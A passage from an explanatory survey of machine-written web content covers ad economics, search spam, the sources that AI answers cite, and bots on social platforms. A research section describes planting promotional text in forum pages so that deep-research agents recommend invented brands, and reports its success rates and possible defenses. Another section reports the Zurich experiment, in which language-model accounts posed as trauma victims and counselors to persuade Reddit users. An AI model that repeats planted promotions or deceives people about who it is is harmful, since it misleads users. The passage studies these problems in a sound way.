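At $5 per thousand visits, $1 million equals the income from 200 million visits, and $55,000 equals the income from 11 million. It is impossible to tell whether either sum covers the publisher's losses without its traffic figures. The right to leave may raise such payments in time, since a publisher can now threaten to withdraw, but a site that Google could easily replace has little bargaining power.

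### Does the web behave like a market for lemons?

One explanation for why good publishers might disappear comes from George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, which describes a market for used cars whose quality only the seller knows. In the simplest version, quality is a number x that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both better off.

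If the price is p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p ÷ 2. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart will pay 1.5 times that average, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This holds at any price up to 2. Above 2, the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car is sold, even though every buyer and seller would have liked to trade.

Suppose a thousand ad impressions on a careful site are worth $8 to the advertiser and cost the publisher $5 to supply, while a thousand on a careless site are worth $2 and cost 50 cents. (These numbers are invented.) If buyers can't tell the two apart, they offer the average value. When half the impressions are on careful sites, the average is $5, and careful publishers just cover their costs. When the share is any smaller, the price falls below $5, careful publishers stop selling, and the price drops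 to $2. Cheap machine text makes that outcome more likely by adding careless impressions.

Ad buyers, however, are better informed than Akerlof's car buyers. The buying program receives the page's address before it bids. Advertisers can keep lists of excluded sites, pay a verification firm or buy directly from a publisher they know, and some ad networks screen the sites they accept. In the ANA's 2023 figures, impressions on made-for-advertising sites cost about a third less than those on other sites. That discount may have been too small, because an ad that shares the screen with a dozen others may be worth almost nothing. To the extent that it was too small, careful publishers were subsidizing the rest. The smaller shares that made-for-advertising sites had in later audits suggest that buyers could avoid these sites once they looked for them.

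Akerlof's model fits readers better in one respect, because they can't inspect a page before opening it. The publisher collects its CPM when the ads load, even if the reader realizes after two sentences that the article is useless. Akerlof thought that brand names and guarantees could repair such markets, since a seller with a reputation loses future sales by cheating. A site with an invented author and no newsletter has little reputation to lose. But readers pay no price that could fall, and low ad rates don't drive out the many people who write for the web without expecting income. Machine-written pages also aren't all lemons, since a plumber's generated page about frozen pipes may be accurate.

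Good sellers have withdrawn most clearly from the market for AI training text, where the usual price is zero. Liu cites two studies in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers several times as often as sites that publish misinformation. Publishers lose little by blocking a training crawler, because their sites keep their place in search. Developers who obey the blocks are left with a worse selection of news, as expected from Akerlof's model. The same publishers stayed in AI Overviews, because leaving would have lost them their remaining clicks.

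## Machine-written pages and planted recommendations in search and AI answers

A machine-written page that costs ten cents to produce earns nothing until someone visits it, usually through a search engine and increasingly through a link in an AI answer. How much machine-written text people read on the web therefore depends largely on which pages these systems rank and cite.

### Whether search results have become worse

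*It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) quotes Lily Ray, a search marketer with 14 years' experience, who blamed the poor results on a change Google made during 2023 to favor posts by ordinary users. Spammers responded by putting links on Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites that let them post. Ray sees more results pages than most people, but one person's impression can't show how much results have changed or why.

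To measure a decline in search quality, researchers have to run the same queries at different dates and judge the results by the same standard. That standard is hard to choose. Software can count affiliate links or estimate how simple a text is, but a plain page full of affiliate links may be what someone buying a kettle needs. Researchers also have to separate changes in an engine's ranking from changes in the web. If half of all new articles about kettles are machine-written, an engine that ranks pages as well as ever will still show more machine text than it did in 2021. Running the queries on several engines helps, since a fault in one engine's ranking shouldn't show up in the others.

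*A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure such spam. (SEO, or search engine optimization, means adjusting pages so that they rank higher.) For a year, the researchers collected results for 7,392 product-review queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Only a small portion of the product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, which earns a site commission, but most of the results did, according to 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*. Higher-ranked pages also showed more optimization and more signs of low text quality. This doesn't necessarily mean the engines favor pages that earn commission, because sites that earn it have more reason to work on their ranking.

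The 404 Media headline makes a stronger claim about change over time than the study's evidence supports. Google's results seemed to contain somewhat less affiliate spam as the year went on, while text quality fell on all three engines, according to a passage quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Is Getting Worse*. The fall on all three suggests that the web itself was getting worse, not just Google's ranking. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* quotes the study's conclusion that ranking updates help only temporarily and that search engines seem to be losing to the spammers.

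Google told Fortune that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and didn't reflect the overall quality of Search. The objection is fair, because commissions give spammers more reason to target product reviews than, for example, questions about comets. The findings may not extend to other searches, but they still matter because people looking for reviews are often about to spend money.

### How machine-written pages rank

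More recent studies mostly measure how well machine-written pages rank, which is easier than measuring whether results have become worse. He and Govindan found that machine-written sites ranked only slightly below the others on Bing. The largest recent count for Google comes from Ahrefs, which sells search tools to marketers. Ahrefs collected the top ten results for 100,000 queries in June 2026 (Law 2026, *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*). About 150,000 of those million pages were in its database and had enough text for its detector, which estimates how much of a page came from AI. Ahrefs also sampled about 100,000 other pages, one per site, to check whether Google had indexed them.

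| Estimated AI text on the page | Share of top-three results | Share of sampled pages in Google's index |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 54.7% | 49.3% |
| 20% to 50% | 27.5% | 43.4% |
| 50% to 80% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| 80% or more | 9.0% | 40.4% |

Pages with at least 80% AI text made up 8.4% of first-place results and 11.7% of tenth-place results, so they become only slightly rarer toward the top. They made up about 20% of a third Ahrefs sample, of about 81,000 pages whose search statistics the company could see. That is twice their average share of the top ten, which suggests that they reach the first page about half as often as would be expected from their numbers. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different sets of sites.

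These findings don't show that Google recognizes AI text and demotes it. Law thinks such pages rank lower mainly because they tend to be lower in quality, and notes that they may also be on newer sites with less standing. The study can't separate these explanations. Law also gives no error rates for the detector, and some of the 17% AI text the detector reported in the median first-place result may be human writing.

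Ahrefs found no sudden drop in how often machine-written pages appeared in search over the months it tracked. But its sample contains only pages that were still online, so it leaves out any site whose owner shut it down after it lost its visitors. Marketers have shared many examples of sites whose traffic rose steeply after they published AI text in bulk, then collapsed. They call this pattern "Mount AI".

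In an experiment, SE Ranking, another seller of search tools, followed 20 sites through such a collapse. It registered a new domain for each site, gave each a different subject, and published 100 how-to articles on each in November 2024 (Khromova 2026, *How AI-generated content performs in search*). It generated the articles in one click, did not edit them, and added no images or links between pages. The queries it targeted averaged 106 searches a month, so competition was light.

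Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* follows 2,000 AI-generated articles for 16 months. Google indexed 71% of them within 36 days, and 28% ranked in the top 100 results, but only 3% did about three months after publication. By month 16, the articles had received 1,381 clicks in total. At the $5 per thousand visits used earlier, those clicks would have earned about $7, while generating the articles at ten cents each would have cost $200. The average article received 0.7 visits and needed 20 to break even.

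SE Ranking did not publish human-written articles on equally new domains for comparison, so the collapse may be due as much to the sites as to the text. Six articles on the company's own blog, drafted by AI and revised by staff, did far better, with almost 2,400 clicks in about a year. But the blog was already established, staff had chosen the subjects for its readers, and one article received 1,661 of the clicks.

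Some owners of machine-written sites take over abandoned domains or join link networks, as He and Govindan found. This makes sense if new domains fail because no other sites link to them, since both methods provide the links that SE Ranking's domains lacked.

### Google's rule against mass-produced pages

Google's spam policies prohibit both methods. They ban buying an expired domain mainly to lift low-value pages in search rankings, and buying or selling links to improve rankings. A separate rule against "scaled content abuse" bans generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google gives the example of using generative AI to produce many pages without adding value, but the rule applies however the pages are made. It also covers thin articles mass-produced by freelancers, and it does not prohibit using a chatbot to write a useful page.

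The rule therefore depends on the owner's purpose and the page's value to readers, and AI detectors measure neither. The 18 recipe and lifestyle sites with more than 290,000 posts under invented names look like obvious candidates for enforcement, but Google would still have to judge that the posts add little. Google relies mostly on automated systems, but sometimes a person reviews a site, which can lead to what Google calls a manual action. Either way, the site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Since April 2026 Google has said that it may also take manual action based on users' spam reports. After a site fixes its violations, the automated systems may take months to detect the change, according to Google's guidance on spam updates, the periodic improvements to those systems.

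The spam update of August 2025 made half of SE Ranking's sites appear in search far more often for about two weeks, although they seem like the kind of site it was meant to push down. The share of pages in the top 100 rose from 3% to 20%. Perhaps the update removed worse spam that had ranked above them. Most of the sites that gained soon fell again.

Spammers can also pay an established site to host their pages. Google's policy against this covers pages placed on a site mainly to exploit its existing ranking. But in the European Economic Area, a manual action under that policy doesn't affect search results. Google may instead rank that part of the site separately.

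### Where AI answers get their sources

An AI answer system usually retrieves a set of pages, and a language model then writes a reply that cites some of them. The sources can be quite different from the ordinary search results for the same query. Grossman, Liu and colleagues tested this in December 2025 by sending 11,500 queries to Google and its Gemini chatbot (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026).

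An AI Overview appeared for 65.6% of the queries, a high figure because the researchers deliberately included many questions. For the 5,000 queries that best represent what people type, the rate was 51.5%. Across query types, it ranged from 17.4% for short shopping queries to 94.6% for complex questions taken from Reddit. The 51.5% is somewhat above the 42% of searches that Agarwal and Sen saw in their experiment. One reason may be that the benchmark counts each query once, while real users repeat many times some searches that bring up an AI Overview less often, such as the name of a site they want to visit.

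The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of pages in both lists by the number in either. The average overlap between AI Overviews and the first page of ordinary results was 0.18. Each list had about nine sources, so they typically shared two or three. Random variation between runs explains only part of this, because two runs of the same query scored 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. Low overlap does not in itself mean poor quality. On a similar measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results matched Bing's even less than they matched the AI Overviews.

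AI Overviews relied less on well-known sites than ordinary search did. The first source was one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 40.0% of queries in AI Overviews, compared with 52.7% in ordinary search. Government and educational sites appeared less often in AI Overviews, while YouTube and other Google-owned sites appeared more often. AI Overviews also cited sites less if they blocked Google-Extended, the robots.txt setting that keeps pages out of Gemini, even though that setting does not apply to AI Overviews.

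A source cited in an AI answer may not support the answer or be the first to have published the information. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview said Paul had won. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account said so. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found invented links and citations to copies of articles instead of the originals. When an answer cites a copy, the site that copied the article gets any clicks.

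### Machine-written pages among the sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked how many of the pages cited in AI answers were machine-written. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same web interfaces that ordinary users see. The four cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 73% of them, and Pangram's commercial detector classed about 16% of those as AI-generated.

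Copilot had the highest share, 27.8%, followed by Gemini with 14.7%, Perplexity with 9.4% and ChatGPT with 7.3%. These figures are probably too low, because the totals seem to include sources that the researchers couldn't read. ChatGPT's 7.3%, for example, is 765 of the 10,453 sources it cited. If the researchers could read 73% of those, as they could overall, its share of readable sources was about 10%.

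Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and it missed 31%. If the journalists were right about every article and the detector made no false alarms, the corrected share of machine-written sources would be about 23%, up from 16%. That is still below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English pages with at least a paragraph of text. But the comparison doesn't show that the four services filter out machine text, because these questions often led to Wikipedia, government sites and scientific journals, where such text should be less common than on the web as a whole.

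Factually, a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", was among the most-cited machine-written sources, so in that case a chatbot's answer drew on another AI's answer. Others were scientific papers in a US government archive, so a flagged source isn't necessarily a bad one. Nearly all the machine-written sources came from outside the 25 most-cited sites and were spread over more than 1,700 others. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them.

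*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages AI Overviews cite with those ordinary search ranks, using queries on subjects such as health and money, where bad advice can do harm. AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones even at equal rank, mostly because of cited pages that weren't among the ranked results. This fits the finding by Grossman and colleagues that AI Overviews also cite less popular sites, since machine text is most common on sites that few others link to.

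### Writing for the model

A company that wants chatbots to recommend its kettle can try to write pages that models will retrieve and cite. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, or GEO. Much of it is ordinary publicity, such as a manufacturer's page that clearly states what the product does and backs up its claims. Whether GEO works is disputed.

*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a system that automatically finds questions to which AI answers never mention a client's brand, generates articles aimed at those questions, and then measures the answers again. The paper doesn't claim that the articles increase citations, and leaves that question to a randomized trial. If they do, the articles can pay for themselves without ads or readers, because the client profits when the model repeats the brand's name to someone who then buys.

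In a planted recommendation, an outsider puts promotional text where a model is likely to read it, often on someone else's site, and presents it as independent opinion. Unlike a mention that the chatbot's operator sells, it earns the operator nothing.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist. In less than a day, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the page by searching, because developers don't retrain models that quickly. The claim was easy to plant, since presumably nobody else had written about the subject. Planting a false claim about the best kettle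 should be harder, because the model would also find genuine reviews.

### The Cornell Tech experiment

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this harder case at Cornell Tech. They studied deep-research agents, programs that split a question into many searches, read the results and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and restaurants, the agents kept finding the same pages from sites where anyone can post, so running many searches may not protect them from a single bad page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

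The researchers then invented brands and added short promotional texts for them to the pages that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and inserted the text before the agent read them, so nothing was posted online. For each topic, they altered one page for each of three open-source agents.

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the brand when it did | Reports naming the brand overall |
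|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38% to 51%, but this counts only the reports for which the agent had found the altered page. The last column, which covers all reports, is a better guide to what a user would experience. It shows that the agents named the invented brand in roughly a fifth to over a third of reports.

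Success also depended on the subject. All three agents fairly often suggested an unknown alternative to a roadside-assistance club, but seldom an unknown cryptocurrency. In another test, of 460 questions about dietary supplements and similar substances, 10% of one agent's reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

Real attempts would probably succeed less often. The simulation assumes that the text stays up long enough for a search engine to index it, but moderators may delete it first. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones far surpass. The researchers also chose subjects on which people tend to consult forums. They didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant posting false claims on the live web, but they counted the sources those products cite. Sites where anyone can post supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and only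 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, though citations don't show everything an agent has read.

### What defenses can do

Ignoring every site where people can post would block recommendations planted there, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would also make reports worse, since forum users often know things that official pages leave out. They measured only a slight drop, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, though they think the scale is poor at detecting what firsthand experience adds. That loss seems minor for a question about which antivirus program to buy, but it would matter more to someone trying to cancel a cable subscription, since other customers' experience may be the best source available.

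Filtering out suspicious text is harder. The researchers tried Binoculars and two simpler methods that also judge how predictable a text is. None did much better than guessing, with scores of at most 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that looks for garbled writing would throw out real people's comments first. The most practical defense may be to have a language model judge whether each passage reads like a promotion. The researchers estimate that checking only user-posted pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls an agent makes to its model, but they didn't test how well this would work.

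Checking the finished report doesn't help much either. The planted text changed only a small part of the report, so an altered report looked much like the clean one for the same question, and a user would have no clean copy to compare it with.

On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search to its definition of spam, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. The same day, it published a guide for site owners who want their pages to appear in those responses, so it doesn't object to all writing for AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that the change applies existing rules to AI answers and adds no new ones. Google's June 2026 spam update enforces the wider definition, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

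Google can rank a company's own pages lower if they break its rules, but this penalty works less well against a comment planted on Reddit. Demoting the page would also bury other people's comments, and the person who planted the comment can post again elsewhere. Much of the work of removing planted comments therefore falls to volunteers. Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have noticed a flood of promotional text from brands that want AI tools to repeat it, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. After the Cornell Tech researchers released a draft of their paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements said they were already seeing such attempts, and they tightened their rules. If moderators delete a comment quickly enough, it may never reach a search index or any chatbot that relies on one, whereas Google's rule protects only its own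 search results and AI answers.

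## Bots and AI-generated posts on social platforms

Brands that plant comments on Reddit are trying to reach a chatbot's users, but most people who fill social platforms with machine-made posts want an audience on the platform itself. That audience is easier to reach than readers on the open web. A new website usually needs links from other sites before a search engine ranks it well, whereas recommenders, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, routinely try out new posts from unknown accounts.

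### How a post earns money

A typical recommender shows a new post to a few people and records whether they pause on it, like it, comment or share it. If enough of them do, it shows the post to more people, including people who don't follow the account. On Facebook, posts from Pages that users did not follow rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, according to DiResta and Goldstein's *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024).

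Some platforms pay account owners directly. In 2025 YouTube paid them 55% of the advertising income from ordinary videos and 45% of a shared pool for Shorts, its short vertical videos. X bases its payments on engagement from paying subscribers. Owners can also sell an account to a buyer who wants its followers, or post links to an outside site that carries ads.

Suppose a Facebook post reaches 100,000 people and one in 200 follows its link. At the $5 per thousand visits used earlier, those 500 visits earn $2.50. If an AI-generated image costs two cents, a hundred posts cost $2, and one success of this size pays for 99 failures. An illustrator who charged $50 for the image would need a post that reached two million people. (All these figures are invented.)

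Automation also cuts the other costs. A language model can write twenty captions so the owner can see which one gets a response. Bots can supply the first likes and comments, which may lead the platform's recommendation algorithm to show the post more widely. Software can log in to many accounts and post on a schedule. A language model can also write the site the post links to.

In early 2024, DiResta and Goldstein studied 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 71,000 followers. Captions such as "Made it with my own hands" invited praise for woodcarvings and cakes that didn't exist. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, had the same caption and drew 209,000 engagements. A picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

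Spam Pages put a link in the first comment under the image, often to a site crowded with ads. Some of those sites seemed to consist mainly of AI-written articles. Other Pages offered products that didn't exist or tried to get commenters' personal details. Of the 120 Pages, 46 had changed their names. "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers when someone took it over in December 2023. It gained roughly 300,000 followers within a week. The researchers chose Pages because they posted AI images, so the sample shows how the business works but not how common it is. They also couldn't see what the owners earned.

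### AI text on Medium, Quora, Reddit and LinkedIn

Detectors need a fair amount of text, so the best counts come from platforms where people write at length. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on the output of 12 language models, including human posts that a model had only polished. They ran it on about 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024. On Medium, a blogging platform, the share of posts it flagged rose from 1.8% to 37.0% by October 2024. On Quora, a question-and-answer site, the share peaked at 39.0% in August 2023 and had fallen to about 20% by autumn 2024. The paper's abstract gives only the Quora peak, which people often quote as if it were the current level. On Reddit, the share rose from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024.

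The Reddit figure is so close to the detector's false-alarm rate of 1.7% that most of the flags were probably mistakes. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covered 51 large Reddit communities over the same period and also found little AI text overall, though the share peaked higher in some communities. It reached 8.5% of comments in r/teenagers in February 2023 but never exceeded 1.3% in r/politics. They counted only comments of at least 250 tokens, or a little under 200 words, which excluded about three quarters of all comments.

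A newer paper, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), reports that Reddit posts and comments from 2024–25 get almost the same AI-detector scores as those from 2021–22. But the main detector does not reliably recognize machine-written comments, so it could miss a large increase in them. Reddit probably has much less long AI text than Medium. This may be partly because Medium pays some writers according to how long members read, while Reddit comments usually earn nothing.

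The most recent large sample comes from LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 995,629 posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. The detector classified 23.2% of them as "AI-generated". It also classified 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT that way.

The table shows each flagged share corrected for false alarms with the formula given earlier, assuming the detector catches 98% of AI text. Sun and colleagues' detector caught roughly that much on their own test set. If a detector catches less on real posts, the true share is higher than the table shows.

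| Platform | Period | Flagged as AI | False alarms on human text | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | October 2024 | 37.0% | 1.8% | 37% |
| Quora | Autumn 2024 | 19.8% | 1.4% | 19% |
| Reddit | July 2024 | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| LinkedIn | June 2025 to February 2026 | 23.2% | 6.6% | 18% |

The LinkedIn row leaves out posts that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. The detector labeled 41.9% of the old posts "human-written" but only 15.3% of the recent ones. If it still recognizes human writing at the same rate, at most 37% of recent posts (15.3 divided by 41.9) were written without help from AI. People may have since picked up chatbots' phrasing, which would make that limit too low.

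On Medium, articles flagged as AI got an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for the others, and the gap remained when Sun and colleagues compared authors with similar numbers of followers. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that AI-assisted posts got slightly more engagement. They compared posts by the same author to remove differences in writing ability, and found that engagement rose by 1.5% for each 0.1 increase in a post's score on the detector's scale from 0 to 1. Length, links and a few other features of the posts accounted for 92% of this small effect. AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, and both are associated with more engagement on LinkedIn.

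Authors who increased their use of AI posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the study period, and their engagement per post rose by 5.6%. Engagement per post fell by 6.4% for authors who cut back. These figures don't show that AI caused the gain, because someone who cares more about going viral may both use more AI and try harder in other ways. But an account paid by the view benefits from extra posts even if each one does no better than before.

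### AI video on TikTok and YouTube

Counts of AI video are rougher. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 TikTok results for hashtags such as #health and #pope in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. The share with AI-generated imagery ranged from under 3% for health to over 53% for the pope, both in Poland. A single video changes a search's share by about three points, and the Polish average for political hashtags rose from 9% to 28% in ten days. Videos with AI imagery were shared about 15% more often than others. Most people watch TikTok's feed rather than search for hashtags, so their exposure may be quite different.

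The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in late 2025 and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts it was shown were AI-generated. The account had no viewing history, so this result describes what YouTube shows new users. Kapwing also checked 15,000 of the most popular channels, 100 from each country, and found 278 that carried only low-quality AI video. Those channels had 63 billion views in total. Kapwing used typical ad rates to estimate that they earned $117 million a year, but it couldn't tell which channels YouTube was paying.

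The supply of AI-generated video is far larger than any of these counts. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that the main video generators make about 6.2 billion videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from xAI's Grok Imagine. Most of the total comes from the companies' own figures, and nobody knows how many of the videos people post.

### Why counts of bots on X disagree

Estimates of the share of automated accounts on X, formerly Twitter, range from under 1% to over 40%. The company's disclosures put false or spam accounts below 5%, according to *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026). The paper compares that figure with a research dataset in which bots made up 43% of the accounts and produced 52% of the posts. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites a much-repeated estimate that 9% to 15% of users were bots in 2017.

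These figures measure different things. Twitter's 5% was the share of fake or spam accounts among its "monetizable daily active users", the people and accounts it could show ads to on a given day. An openly automated account can be a bot without being spam. Researchers assemble labeled datasets, often to train detectors, and the mix of bots and people in them need not match the platform's. If bots post more than people do, their share of posts will also exceed their share of accounts.

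Estimates of how many accounts are bots depend on the cutoff as much as on the sample. Many researchers used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that scores a Twitter account from 0 to 1 for signs of automation. Published studies have used cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.76, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who shared false news. The researchers checked by hand all 272 accounts in their sample that scored above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. The rest were apparently people who posted a great deal. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) used a cutoff of 0.9 for Indian accounts that copied misinformation and found that 0.8% of 5,493 were bots.

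False alarms also inflate the count when bots are rare, as they do with AI text. If 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 40 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the 950 people, it flags 135 accounts. A true share of 5% would be measured as 13.5%, which is within the range of the 2017 estimate.

Outsiders can now do little to settle the matter. Botometer lost its access to Twitter's data in mid-2023 and has offered only past scores since September 2024, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). It lost that access before language models made it cheap to run an account that replies sensibly, so the best-known bot-detection tool can't assess the accounts people now worry about most.

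### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out whether bots change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that persuade them, so the forum keeps a public record of successful arguments.

From November 2024 to March 2025 the researchers used accounts there to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without telling users or moderators. They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the model was given only the post. In the second, the researchers used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their Reddit history, and gave these guesses to the model writing the comment so that it could tailor its argument. In the third, they used a model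 trained further on comments that had already won deltas. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

Their draft paper reported that the tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time and the untailored ones 17%. Comments from the model trained on past winners earned one 9% of the time, and ordinary human comments 3%. Tailoring made little difference, but all three treatments beat the human average. That average includes people who wrote only a sentence or two, so a careful human debater is a harder comparison. The tailored comments still did better than about 99% of individual users. The AI accounts could also invent relevant personal histories, which an honest person wouldn't do, so the experiment can't show how much of their success came from the arguments and how much from the lies.

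The accounts' false identities caused much of the anger when the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. One account had posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Nobody had agreed to take part, though the researchers told the models that the users had consented. The researchers had profiled users, some of whom were discussing painful subjects, and lied to them to see what would change their minds. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without deceiving anyone.

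The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it, since people with worse motives could do the same in secret. That is a reason to study the question, but it doesn't show that deception was necessary. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so the results have never gone through peer review.

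### More AI text without more influence

The comments in the Zurich experiment went to people who had asked to hear counterarguments. Most posts first have to get someone's attention, and a change at the petition site Change.org shows that better writing can do little to attract it. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. The comparison is based on who had access to the tool, so it doesn't need an AI detector. The researchers estimate that over half the petitions written with access were AI-generated.

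The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110, and its reading level rose by a grade and a half. The average similarity between two petitions also rose, by 23%. Independent raters thought the petitions from people with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points. The interval around that estimate runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have done no harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

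When people wrote one petition before the tool arrived and another afterwards, the second had 25% lower odds of getting a comment. This is limited evidence that the tool hurt petitions, because second petitions seem to do worse with or without it. The odds fell by about 18% for writers who had no access for either petition and by 34% for those who had access for both.

Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool improved the wording but not the substance, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people promote a petition less when they didn't really write it. A simpler possibility is that readers have limited attention, so a well-written petition stands out less once most of the others are well written too. That would explain why a LinkedIn author can gain by using AI while a whole platform that adopts it doesn't.

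### Political campaigns

The owner of a spam Page earns money from views, whether or not viewers believe the content. A political campaign needs the right people to believe its content, which is harder to automate. In 2024, when OpenAI first reported banning such campaigns, the company's Ben Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by LAist, that AI can supply the content but not a credible way to put it in front of people.

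OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who automated much of their routine work, using ChatGPT to write posts and to get code for automatic logins and interactions on several platforms. They also invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned two sets of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, whose operators had reached an audience. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a front research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The group also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group invented seven journalists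 and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. It also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns from 1 to 6. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it rated the Russian campaign 5, the Iranian articles 4 and the Iranian comments 2. The 5 is the highest rating OpenAI has given to a campaign it disrupted. A 2 means that a campaign was active on several platforms but OpenAI found little sign that identifiable real people picked up its content. The mass commenting, the part that resembles a bot farm, therefore had limited reach. The parts that spread further relied on real employees and editors, and the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for reports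 to their superiors, not for propaganda.

Those reports credited the operators with events they had nothing to do with, so a campaign's own account of its success may be unreliable. OpenAI's evidence also covers only campaigns that used its models and got caught. Even a campaign that reaches many people may not persuade them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion. Commercial and political motives can also overlap, since the Iranian campaign looked to OpenAI like the work of a commercial firm for hire.

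### Labels and payment rules

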